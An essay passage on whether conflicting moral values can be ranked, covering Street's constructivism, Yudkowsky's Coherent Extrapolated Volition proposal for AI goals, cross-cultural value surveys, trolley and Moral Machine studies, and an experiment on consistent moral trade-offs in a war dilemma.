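Allan Gibbard invented a version of the emperor Caligula whose only basic aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula has all the facts, his aims fit together perfectly, and he still endorses them on reflection. According to Street's constructivism, his values give him a reason to torture people, a conclusion most readers find repugnant.

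Street accepts the conclusion but tries to make it less alarming. She argues that hardly any human being could have values like that without contradicting something else he cared about. If we imagined such a creature in full detail, she argues, he would seem more like an alien than a cruel man. She adds that whatever reasons he has, the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him.

Street gives a similar treatment to Derek Parfit's imagined man who cares about his own pain except on future Tuesdays, and who would happily schedule agony for one. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of her readings of the case, on which the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets what he scheduled. His earlier and later selves then want conflicting things, so he isn't coherent. If he still didn't mind when Tuesday came, he would be very strange, but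 it would be less obvious what mistake he was making.

Christine Korsgaard and other Kantian constructivists think Street concedes too much. They hold that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to some moral principles, including respect for other people, so Caligula must be making a mistake. Street's Humean constructivism denies that reasoning alone commits anyone to particular values. Hopster (2017) argues that Humean constructivists can still account for the objectivity of moral talk at least as well as realists.

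Street may take comfort in how rare Caligulas are, but Smith cannot, because he needs every possible fully rational person to converge. Even a merely possible Caligula would be a counterexample. Someone asking only whether actual people would agree can ignore Caligula, but Marta and Anton are much harder to ignore, because there is nothing alien about either of them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

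In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a standard of this kind for an extremely powerful AI. The AI should do what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it has a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, despite his decision to take A. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the murder, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. The AI would take the actual minds of everyone now living as its fixed starting point and predict such changes in them, including how people would influence one another.

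Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong with the prediction. Spread is unpredictability, as when Marta's final view depends on which story she hears first. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would resent the official's choice whichever applicant got the post. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Marta as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

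The AI would act only where extrapolated wishes cohere, which depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI would also need more agreement to bring about a specific future than to prevent one. Where wishes diverge, it should leave options open. If the whole prediction becomes too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky would let the designers try a few plausible definitions of what humanity wants, but would not let them force agreement where there is none. If humanity remained divided between Martas and Antons, the AI would not choose between them, and people would still need a vote or some other way to decide.

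He did expect a good deal of agreement. Many disputes depend on mistakes of fact or poor reasoning, and he thought that different people's love can be combined in a way that their hatred cannot, because enemies want each other to lose, while people who love everyone want the same things. But most people do not love everyone equally, and two loving mothers can each want the same job for her own son.

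*CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, includes the opposite prediction, that coherence becomes harder the more we extrapolate. People's ideals may differ more than their everyday wants, so turning them into the people they wish they were could make them disagree more. One participant would rather combine humanity's present wishes first and then extrapolate the result. The order could change the outcome, just as the order of arguments could for Marta.

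Yudkowsky was revising the proposal before he had finished the essay, which includes a note he described as "already obsolete". He had come to think he was confusing a starting procedure with a description of a pleasant world. CEV was meant to be a way to find out what people wanted, and they might want to replace CEV.

In his later account on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI, he still considers CEV the ideal goal for a superintelligence that its makers could align perfectly, but far too difficult for their first attempt. He says they should first build an AI for limited tasks. An AI following CEV should act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, so it would prevent human extinction but let people choose their own pizza toppings. If nothing coheres, he thinks the designers have probably defined the wishes badly. The pizza example makes divergence look harmless because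 everyone can have a different topping, whereas the official has only one post to fill.

Most people might also agree on something bad. In 2004, Yudkowsky admitted that a selfish 80 percent of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He refused to build in a list of rights because the programmers might choose the wrong ones and would be imposing their own will, but he allowed for a final judge who could stop the AI. The Arbital account adds a fallback that would leave out any part of a person's extrapolated will that would ignore everyone else if it had the power.

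It had also suggested that extrapolated people might bargain in a kind of parliament, so that a minority could spend its influence on what mattered most to it. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one version, in which a random person becomes dictator if negotiation fails. Suppose 1 percent of people genuinely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A 1 percent chance of hell then cancels the value of a guaranteed heaven, so the others would concede almost anything to avoid it. Yudkowsky concludes that this is reason enough not to start from a random dictator, and adds that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt anyway.

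A commenter on the same page doubts that people would even agree on whom to include. One proposal gives equal weight to everyone alive, but some people might prefer to include animals or the dead, or to weight people by their present influence. Great wealth might let everyone live a happy, normal life. But the commenter points out that many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and that satisfying any one of those preferences uses resources that could have gone to another.

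## Whether cultures rank their shared values alike

Curry and colleagues had the impression that cultures rank their shared values differently. Family seemed to take priority over the group in some of their sixty societies, and the reverse seemed true in others. Some peoples felt an overwhelming obligation to take revenge, while others gave up revenge to keep the peace within the group. But nobody measured these rankings, and they cannot be inferred from the counts of favourable passages. Ethnographers reported approval of respect for property in more societies than approval of bravery, but this does not mean that people value respect for property more.

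The theory of morality as cooperation predicts that cultures will rank their shared values differently. A people who depend on relatives for nearly everything should give family more weight than a people who live by trading with strangers. Curry and his co-authors could not test this prediction with their data.

### A common order of importance

The best evidence for a shared ranking comes from surveys that use Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that guide people's lives across many situations, and sorts them into ten types. These include pleasure and excitement, which few people would call moral, so the ranking covers more than moral values.

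Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how people in 63 nations rate values. Their data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations or parts of them, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students in 54. Each person rated more than fifty values, such as honesty, social justice, obedience and wealth, as guiding principles in their own life, from –1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi adjusted the averages because people in some nations rate everything higher.

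The table gives the average ratings in the 13 nations, followed by the rankings of two groups that Schwartz and Bardi examined more closely.

| Type of value | Central concern | Average rating, 13 nations | Rank, Singapore teachers | Rank, US students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one sees often | 4.72 | 2 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 | 5 | 4 |
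| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 | 4 | 7 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4.38 | 1 | 6 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 4.19 | 3 | 5 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 3.85 | 6 | 2 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 | 8 | 3 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | 2.85 | 7 | 9 |
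| Power | Status and control over others | 2.35 | 10 | 10 |

On average, teachers and students around the world ranked the values in nearly the same order. Schwartz and Bardi then measured how closely each nation's ratings matched the average of the others. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell exactly together. The mean correlation for the 13 national samples was 0.92, and the lowest was Chile's, at 0.80. The mean was 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

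The main exceptions were the samples of black Africans, who on average rated conformity above all other values and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. The correlation for Ugandan students was only 0.57. Students in Fiji and the Philippines also put conformity first. Answers in some of these samples were unreliable, perhaps because respondents weren't used to rating abstract words on a numerical scale, but all the black African samples showed the same alternative order.

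Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, re-examined the question using three much larger datasets, each with a different measure of values. They too found more consensus than disagreement across countries, with conformity again the exception, and they rejected strong claims that culture determines people's values.

In many countries, people say they care more about being helpful and honest than about being rich and powerful. These findings count against the view that each culture has its own scale of values.

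### What a high correlation can hide

The Singaporean teachers and the American students each have a correlation of 0.89 with the worldwide average for their occupation. Yet the Singaporeans rank security first, while the Americans rank it sixth, behind achievement and pleasure. The two groups order 15 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten value types in opposite ways. Comparing teachers with students probably explains little of this, since the worldwide averages for the two occupations differ in the order of only three pairs.

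The correlations are high partly because almost everyone puts power, tradition and stimulation near the bottom. If we recalculate from the published averages without those three, the American students' correlation falls from 0.89 to about 0.22. Removing extreme values usually lowers a correlation, and the Singaporeans' falls only to 0.83, so the agreement on values higher up the list is real. But it varies between groups, and the harder moral conflicts are mostly between values near the top, since few people struggle to choose between being helpful and being powerful.

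Even the average order is partly uncertain, because the differences between self-direction, universalism and security in the 13 national samples were too small to be statistically significant.

An average can also misrepresent the people it describes. Suppose six of ten townspeople rate family 5 and the group 4, while the other four rate family 2 and the group 7. The average is 3.8 for family and 5.2 for the group, so the town appears to put the group first, although most of its people put family first. Schwartz and Bardi compared national averages. They write of a consensus across individuals as well as societies, but they also say that people within a society can have quite different priorities. Comparing national averages cannot establish agreement between individuals, because two nations could have identical averages even if many people within each disagreed with one another.

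### Rating values and choosing between them

Someone who fills in Schwartz's survey can call both family security and social justice supremely important, and may well mean it, because the answers don't require giving up one for the other. An official with only one post to fill does have to choose, and will disappoint somebody.

Ratings also leave out how much is at stake in a particular choice. A woman who rates loyalty 6 and equality 5 might not accept a great deal of inequality for a little loyalty. A broad type of value can also contain both sides of a conflict. Schwartz's benevolence includes being loyal and being responsible, so the official could act from benevolence whether she hired her brother out of loyalty or turned him away out of responsibility.

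In *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods directly. In their first study, 75 students in the United Kingdom filled in the standard questionnaire on five moral concerns proposed by moral foundations theory. They also made 160 quick choices, each between two short phrases. For example, they might decide whether it is better to "treat everyone equally" or to "protect defenceless animals", or whether it is worse to be cruel or selfish.

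On the questionnaire, care and fairness tied at 3.9 out of 5. When the students had to choose, they picked care in 70 percent of the pairs that included it and fairness in 57 percent of its pairs. Purity came last on the questionnaire, but authority came last in the choices.

For each student, the researchers measured how well the two orders matched, on a scale from –1 (completely reversed) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.5, so, ignoring ties, the two methods agreed on about three out of four pairs of foundations. One student's score was –0.89, an almost complete reversal. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because answers to the questionnaire's items on care were not very consistent with one another. Quick choices between phrases also don't necessarily reveal what someone would do after thinking about an actual case. Still, if ratings can match choices this poorly among students in one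 country, they are weak evidence that people in different countries would make the same choices.

People in the same country may also rank these values differently. Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and her co-authors cite many earlier studies in which liberals endorsed care and fairness more strongly than loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives endorsed all five about equally.

### The best man and the ticket

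In a study published in 1992, the psychologists Joan Miller and David Bersoff asked children and young adults in New Haven, in the United States, and Mysore, in southern India, to choose between obligations.

In one of their stories, a man is travelling to his best friend's wedding with the rings. Somebody steals his wallet, with his ticket in it, and nobody will lend him money for another ticket. Then he notices a ticket in a coat that a well-dressed stranger has left unattended. He can take the ticket and deliver the rings, or leave it and miss the wedding.

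According to an article in Boston Review, 85 percent of the adults and 98 percent of the children in Mysore said he should take it, while most Americans of all ages said he should not. The Americans tended to appeal to justice, and the Indians to the man's obligations to his friend. Each group could still hold the other's value, since Americans also believe in keeping promises to friends and people in Mysore also disapprove of theft.

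This is the clearest case of two cultures giving opposite verdicts on a conflict between shared values, but it is less clear that they weigh those values differently. The Indians also pointed out that the stranger would lose little, while the harm to the wedding would be great. If missing rings would do more damage to a wedding in Mysore than to one in New Haven, people in both cities could give friendship and property the same weights and still disagree about the ticket. To separate the weight people give each value from the size of the harm, researchers would have to vary each harm and find the point at which people in each city changed their minds.

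The story also allows only two answers, and some people reject both. The same article quotes an elder from a Maisin village in Papua New Guinea, who said that if a man stole because nobody in the community had helped him, "we had caused that problem". The elder saw the important mistake as the community's earlier refusal to help.

### Trolleys in 42 countries

Psychologists have gathered much more data on trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries to three versions. In the first, a man can pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley will stop only because it hits the person there. In the third, the man has to push somebody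 off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

In all 42 countries, more people accepted the sacrifice in the switch case than in the loop case, and more accepted it in the loop case than in the footbridge case. The averages across countries were 81, 72 and 51 percent, respectively. This shared order is hard to explain by local custom.

Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016) found a similar pattern in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, for which 327 Russians and 332 people from English-speaking Western countries rated 30 such stories online. Both groups thought it worse to cause a death by acting than by failing to act, worse to use a person's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, and worse to kill with physical contact than without it. But in a study that Arutyunova and colleagues cite, rural Mayans judged harmful acts and harmful omissions about equally, though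 they also thought it worse to use a death as a means.

Countries differ much more in how many people accept a given sacrifice. Arutyunova and colleagues cite figures showing that 81 percent of respondents in the United States accepted it in the ordinary switch case, compared with 63 percent in Russia and 52 percent in China. In their own data, the Westerners were also more willing than the Russians to approve of sacrificing one person, but the difference was small and appeared only among men.

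People in different countries can rank the three trolley cases in the same order and still approve of them at different rates. A person approves of an action when saving five people instead of one counts more in its favour than killing somebody in that particular way counts against it. If nearly everyone thinks that pushing someone off the footbridge is worse than pulling a switch, fewer people in every country will approve of pushing, however much weight they give to the lives saved. So people in the 42 countries seem to agree that one way of killing is worse than another, but not on how many lives must be saved to justify either, and they would have to agree on that to resolve a conflict between values in the same way.

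The ordering may also be less relevant to shared values than it appears, because all three versions set saving more people against not killing. Agreement about which version is worst is therefore no evidence of how cultures rank family against group, or friendship against property. The *Boston Review* article, which discussed an earlier online survey of trolley problems, similarly doubted that the survey's consensus would extend to other dilemmas, citing the stolen ticket.

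### Driverless cars with failed brakes

The Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018) varied many more considerations. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and decided whom it should kill. For example, the car might have to hit either two elderly pedestrians crossing legally or a child crossing illegally. The experiment collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The characters varied between scenes, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Young characters, for instance, were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

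The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, China, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster includes most of Latin America, France, and some places under French influence.

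The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women over men. All three clusters had about the same preference for sparing pedestrians who obeyed the law.

Some of these differences correlated with features of the countries. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers, and people in more unequal countries made a bigger distinction between characters of high and low social status. People in more individualistic countries cared more about the number of lives saved.

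The volunteers were mostly young men with a college education, so the experiment does not measure the opinions of whole nations. It also forced them to choose. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later let people answer that a car should treat two kinds of person equally, and most chose that answer when the two differed in traits such as sex, age or social status. So many of the original volunteers may have expressed a preference only because the experiment required one. This affects the estimates for status and sex more than those for the number of lives, which people also care about in many other experiments.

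Forced choices are closer than ratings to the decision that someone like the official faces, but they can make people appear to rank values that they don't actually rank.

### Markets, households and friends

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the African samples put conformity first because many of their members grew up in households of more than ten people, where several generations lived together with little privacy. Such a household needs rules that everybody obeys, and a child who insists on his own way makes trouble for the others. The explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results and did not test it on new data.

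Awad and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept the trolley sacrifices in countries with low relational mobility, where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. When friends are hard to replace, people have more to lose by seeming willing to sacrifice one of them for a good enough reason.

Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, studied the effect of trade on moral values in 943 pre-industrial societies, using a catalogue of 2,564 motifs from folktales and other oral traditions. For each society, he measured how often the motifs involved market concepts, such as trade and money. He also measured how often they involved universalist concepts, such as justice and tolerance, compared with group-based ones, such as family and obedience. On average, a society one standard deviation higher on the market measure was 0.4 of a standard deviation higher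 on universalism. The link remained when he compared only societies less than 100 kilometres apart.

People with universalist values may be more willing to trade. To test whether markets also affect morality, Enke used two conditions that encourage trade but that people probably did not choose because of their values: living near an old trade route, and living where different kinds of vegetation meet, so that neighbours have different goods to exchange. The part of market activity that these conditions predicted was also associated with more universalist folklore. Enke calls this evidence tentative. It would be misleading if routes and landscapes influenced morality in some other way, for example if travellers brought new religions as well as goods.

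Counting concepts in stories is an indirect way to measure values, as Enke admits. A story in which a man's fairness ruins him counts the same as one in which he prospers. The measure is also relative, so it does not show what people in these societies would do if justice required them to turn away a brother.

If Enke is right about the cause, people in market societies may have learned through trade that strangers matter, which people elsewhere missed. Or they may have learned to neglect their relatives when there was money to be made. The folklore fits both descriptions equally well, so anyone who prefers one must already have a view about how much strangers and relatives should count.

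The explanations might still weaken people's confidence in their own rankings. A woman who has always put fairness above family may be troubled to learn that she would probably have put family first if her ancestors had lived farther from a trade route. But a similar explanation applies to someone who does put family first, so neither has gained a reason to adopt the other's ranking.

A ranking of values can suit some conditions better than others. In a port full of foreign merchants, people who cheat outsiders to benefit their cousins will soon have nobody to trade with. In a place without courts, police or poor relief, people who neglect their cousins may have nobody to protect them. Each ranking helps its holders get something they already want, which is a good practical reason to teach it to their children but not yet a reason to think it is right about how much cousins matter.

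Curry and colleagues suggest that a common standard lies behind the different rankings. In their theory, people condemn a cooperative act only if it gets in the way of a greater opportunity for cooperation. If so, the port and the lawless valley could both be favouring whichever value makes more cooperation possible, and reaching opposite rankings because their circumstances differ.

This idea is attractive, and if it is right, societies in similar circumstances should have similar rankings, which better data could test. But to apply the rule, people would need a way to measure cooperation. In the case of the stolen ticket, the Americans could say that cooperation is impossible if travellers steal whatever they need, and the Indians could say the same about friends not turning up when they are needed.

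## How one person weighs conflicting values

Comparing how cultures rank their values makes sense only if the people in them have rankings, and some may not. When Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and her colleagues tested British students, the students' choices between moral concerns often went against their own ratings. An official who would favour her brother on Monday and the stranger on Tuesday, though nothing had changed, would hold two values without ranking one above the other.

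To find out whether a person has such an order, researchers need many judgments from that person about the same two values. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) give an example of such a conflict in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. A forager has caught too few fish to feed his sick brother. His neighbour gives him a little but keeps ten fish for her grandchildren's visit. He could steal none of them, all ten, or perhaps three, which would help his brother somewhat without badly harming her. Guzmán and colleagues call the last answer a compromise judgment because it partly satisfies both values. Researchers cannot observe such judgments with trolley problems, because the only options are to sacrifice a person or not.

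### The war dilemma

Their experiment concerned a war between two countries. Country B's rulers started it, and country A is now certain to win. A can keep fighting B's army, in which case soldiers on both sides will die, bomb B's cities, killing civilians until B surrenders, or do some of each. In one scenario, six million soldiers will die if A does no bombing, and none will die if A kills four million civilians. If A kills fewer civilians than that, every four killed will save about six soldiers.

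In 2016, 1,745 American adults recruited online each considered 21 scenarios and chose the outcome that felt morally right to them. The scenarios put between two and seven million soldiers at risk, and bombing saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers for each civilian killed, so bombing as much as possible always led to the fewest deaths. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes, and the other fifteen also offered compromises, rounded to whole millions.

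Each participant answered the 21 scenarios twice. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other version, either the civilians had supported the war (845 participants) or the soldiers had volunteered (900 participants).

Seventy-one percent of participants made at least one compromise judgment. Those participants chose a compromise 58 percent of the time when one was available, far too often for careless clicking to explain. On average, participants also saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers.

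### Testing for contradictions

The researchers then checked each person's answers for contradictions using the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to test whether one set of preferences could explain all of a shopper's purchases. A person violates the axiom if some of her choices imply that one outcome is better than another, and others imply that the second is at least as good as the first.

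Suppose a woman considers two of the scenarios. In one, she kills three million civilians to save four million soldiers. In the other, she lets seven million soldiers die rather than kill two million civilians to save them.

Her first outcome, X, was four million soldiers saved and no civilians spared. Her second, Y, was two million civilians spared and no soldiers saved. In the first scenario, she could have spared two million civilians and also saved a million soldiers. That is better than Y, and she preferred X to it, so X must be better than Y. In the second scenario, she could have saved seven million soldiers and spared no civilians. That is better than X, and she preferred Y to it, so Y must be better than X. These conclusions contradict each other, so she must give up at least one of her choices. The argument assumes only that saving more people in one group is better if nobody in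 the other group loses by it, and that if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

Across 21 scenarios, a person can commit up to 152 violations. Simulated participants who answered at random committed a median of 61. Between 71 and 78 percent of real participants committed none, depending on the framing.

These percentages slightly overstate how consistent people were, because anyone who always chose the same extreme could not contradict herself, and 367 participants made such choices in both framings. Among people who compromised, between 58 and 64 percent still had no violations. This standard is demanding, since when Guzmán and colleagues took perfectly consistent sets of answers from the baseline framing and changed one answer in each set at random, only 39 percent of the sets remained free of violations.

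Most participants' answers fit a single ordering of the possible outcomes. Guzmán and colleagues think an unconscious moral trade-off system produced these answers. In their account, one part of the system weights each value and uses the weights to assign every conceivable outcome a level of rightness. A second part identifies the available outcomes, and a third selects the one with the highest level. The person is aware only that some option feels most right. Guzmán and colleagues argue that conscious reasoning could not have kept the answers consistent, because the scenarios contain 29 different outcomes and a participant might have had to remember up to 435 comparisons.

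That argument leaves out some simple rules. If every possible split had been available, someone who always saved half the soldiers and spared half the civilians would never have violated the axiom, without having to remember anything. Not all participants followed this rule, because the average share of soldiers saved changed with the number of soldiers saved per civilian sacrificed. But other rules of thumb may produce consistent answers too. The experiment is better evidence that people's judgments fit an ordering than that they have a special mental system for making trade-offs.

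### The same values with different weights

To estimate how much weight people gave each group, Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers in each framing:

v = α^(1/σ)·c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ)·s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here *v* is how right an outcome is, *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* is the number of soldiers saved, and α is the weight on civilians, from 0 to 1. The remaining number, σ, measures how strongly people respond when each civilian death saves more or fewer soldiers. It was between 1.88 and 1.99 in the three framings. If we round it to 2, the formula becomes much simpler:

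v = √(αc) + √((1−α)s)

Because of the square roots, each additional million people saved in a group adds less to *v* than the million before, so saving some people from each group is usually best.

In one scenario, six million soldiers are at risk, and each civilian killed saves two of them. Killing three million civilians would therefore save every soldier. If *c* million of those civilians are spared, *s* million soldiers are saved, where *s* = 6 − 2*c*. At the best outcome, sparing slightly more civilians would add as much to *v* as losing twice as many soldiers would take away. This happens when √(α/*c*) = 2√((1−α)/*s*), which simplifies to *s*/*c* = 4(1−α)/α.

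If α is 0.80, the right-hand side is 1, so equal numbers of civilians and soldiers should live, two million of each. The table gives the results for all three estimated weights, in millions of people.

| Framing | α | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Neither group willing | 0.61 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

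A weight of 0.49 counts the two groups almost equally, but it does not give the utilitarian answer. Killing all three million civilians would have meant three million deaths instead of four million, so a utilitarian could fairly complain that an extra million people die for the sake of balance.

The weights are averages from three different framings, but three people could easily have these weights when thinking about the same war. All three would value the lives of both civilians and soldiers, and none would contradict themselves, but they would disagree about what country A should do.

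People with different weights can make the same choice. Because participants could choose only whole millions, the people with weights of 0.49 and 0.61 would both kill two million civilians and let two million soldiers die. The person with a weight of 0.80 would kill one million civilians and let four million soldiers die.

Some participants never compromised but switched from one extreme to the other as the numbers changed, and they can be consistent too. Marta, who counted a benefit to a relative three times as heavily as an equal benefit to the town, weighs values this way. If she counted each civilian as three soldiers and added up the lives, she would kill no civilians when each civilian death saved two soldiers, and as many as possible when each saved four.

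### Greene's two processes

The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model explains moral conflict differently. In this model, the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge to save several others triggers an automatic emotional response against it, while slower, controlled reasoning favors it because more people would live. Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested in 2012 that such dilemmas feel intractable because the mind treats the two answers as "absolute demands, rather than fungible preferences". They acknowledged that this was speculative and called for a test.

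Guzmán and colleagues regard the war dilemma as that test. If the alarm against killing civilians can't be weighed against anything else, people should spare all the civilians when they follow the alarm and save all the soldiers when they follow reasoning. They should compromise only by accident, and accidental compromises would produce many contradictions. The researchers simulated people who had consistent extreme views but made some compromises at random. Consistency is hardest with six or seven compromises. Of the simulated people who made that many in the baseline framing, only 27 percent had seven or fewer violations, compared with 90 percent of the real participants who did.

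In a published letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023), Greene objected that his model had never ruled out compromises. He also said that the model allows people to respond to how many lives are at stake, and cited his 2014 paper with Amitai Shenhav on how people combine emotional aversion with a utilitarian assessment.

In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that Greene had missed the central finding, that people's compromises were *consistent*. A model that merely permits compromises does not predict this consistency. They added that the 2014 paper tested only how acceptable people found extreme options, and that its model does not specify how many civilians should die.

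The war dilemma seems to refute the idea that a prohibition on killing civilians is always absolute, at least for most of these participants. It is weaker evidence against a revised model in which emotion and reasoning each contribute to one overall assessment. If their contributions had stable weights, this model would be much like the rightness function that Guzmán and colleagues propose, and the remaining dispute would be about where the weights come from. But Cosmides and colleagues are right that someone would have to specify such a model before it could be tested.

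Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, separates two claims in Greene's theory. The first is that automatic processes produce judgments about duties, and the second is that controlled processes produce utilitarian judgments. Either could be true without the other. If the consistent compromises were intuitive, as Guzmán and colleagues believe, they count mainly against the second claim, because the people who made them intuitively considered the number of lives.

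Other psychologists doubt the evidence that made the theory popular. In a 2001 brain-imaging study, Greene and his colleagues found that areas then associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like the footbridge than cases like the switch. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that this was a difference between stories, and did not show that people who approved of pushing the man used different parts of the brain from people who disapproved. They also object to inferring how people reasoned from their answers. If half the people in an experiment pull the switch, half may have reasoned like utilitarians, or everyone may have answered at random.

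In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene says that his dual-process theory needs revision. He still thinks there is strong evidence for two distinct processes, especially from studies of people with brain damage.

### Trades that people refuse to make

People are much less willing to weigh some things against others than the war dilemma suggests. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied what he calls sacred values. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, defines these as values that people treat as infinitely important, so that it is forbidden to compare them with anything else or trade them away. They need not be religious, and can include a flag or human life.

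Tetlock distinguishes taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against an ordinary one such as money, from tragic trade-offs, which set two sacred values against each other. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on either a young boy's liver transplant or the hospital's other needs. Readers were outraged if he chose the other needs. Even if he saved the boy, they thought worse of him when he had taken a long time to decide. In another version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would receive the only available liver, and readers thought better of him when he took a long time to decide.

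The official's choice between her brother and the stranger is more like the second version, and her neighbours would probably respect her for agonising over it. They would respect her less if the stranger offered her a bribe and she took a week to refuse it.

The war dilemma was a tragic trade-off because it set lives against lives. Participants might have reacted very differently if they had been asked how much money country A should save by letting civilians die. Their consistency in this one kind of conflict is therefore no evidence that they would put a price on everything.

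A person who refuses to trade one value against another can still have a determinate ordering. She might give sparing civilians lexical priority over saving soldiers, and if she did so in all 21 scenarios, she would have no violations. But she cannot give two conflicting values priority over everything else, because each would have to rank above the other.

An absolute refusal is also hard to tell from a very high price. A man who turns down a thousand dollars to renounce his country may be following a rule that no sum could outweigh, or he may be waiting for a million. *The price of your soul* distinguishes between these rule-based and cost-benefit ways of processing sacred values. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) cites two brain-imaging studies in which people showed less activity in certain frontal areas when they said they would fight and die for a sacred value than when the value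 was not sacred. This fits the idea that they were not weighing costs and benefits, but the researchers had chosen participants with extreme views, so the result may not hold for most people. Whether anyone is right to refuse such trades depends on whether the values can be compared.

### Consistent people who disagree

The orderings that Guzmán and colleagues found were also specific to a situation. Seventy-eight percent of participants gave different answers under the two framings. Most changed their answers in a way that made sense, and 69 percent never chose to kill more people from a group when its members were unwilling than when they were willing. Someone who gives civilians a weight of 0.61 in one war and 0.80 in another has a definite view about each war but no single weight for civilians. The experiment also covered only one conflict between values, so it cannot show that anyone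 ranks family against group, or friendship against property. All the participants were American, so it provides no evidence about differences between cultures.

A violation of the axiom shows that something is wrong with a person's judgments, but not which judgment is wrong. The absence of violations shows much less, because someone who thought that country B's civilians were worth a hundredth as much as soldiers could pass the test perfectly. In a news story from UC Santa Barbara, Leda Cosmides, one of the researchers, explained that a rightness function represents a person's own preferences.

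Greene has tried to use psychology to decide which moral judgments deserve more trust, in an argument that Dale and Gawronski describe in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*. People's judgments about duties in trolley problems depend partly on personal force, such as whether the killer uses his own muscles to push the victim. Greene thinks that personal force is morally irrelevant, so these judgments are at least somewhat unreliable. Experiments can show that personal force affects people's judgments, but they can't show that it is morally irrelevant. That premise is a moral one, and someone who thinks it is worse to kill with one's own hands will reject it.

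The same is true of the weights in the war dilemma. Two people with weights of 0.61 and 0.80 could check all their answers together and find no contradiction in either set, but they would still disagree about whether to kill a second million civilians to save two million soldiers.

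## Whether conflicting values can be ranked at all

When two consistent people weigh civilians' lives against soldiers' lives differently, one of them may have the right weights. But there may be no right weights, in which case neither person is mistaken and the shared values contain no definite ranking to discover.

### What a correct ranking might look like

The simplest ranking would use lexical priority, which the philosopher James Griffin called "trumping", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Trumping would settle the hiring case in favour of whichever value came first, but it would give terrible answers in some other cases. Suppose the official is minding the town's floodgates when her brother asks for a lift home in the rain. If family trumps the group, she has to fetch him and let the town flood. Ranking the group first would instead require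 her to let him drown whenever saving him would delay the public library's opening by ten minutes.

Griffin also described a weaker relation, in which only *enough* of one value outranks any amount of another. The official could then say that her brother's life outranks any number of library hours but his dry clothes do not. This is much easier to believe, but she would have to draw a line somewhere between wet clothes and death. Wherever she drew it, an injury just above the line would outweigh any number of library hours, and a very slightly milder one would not.

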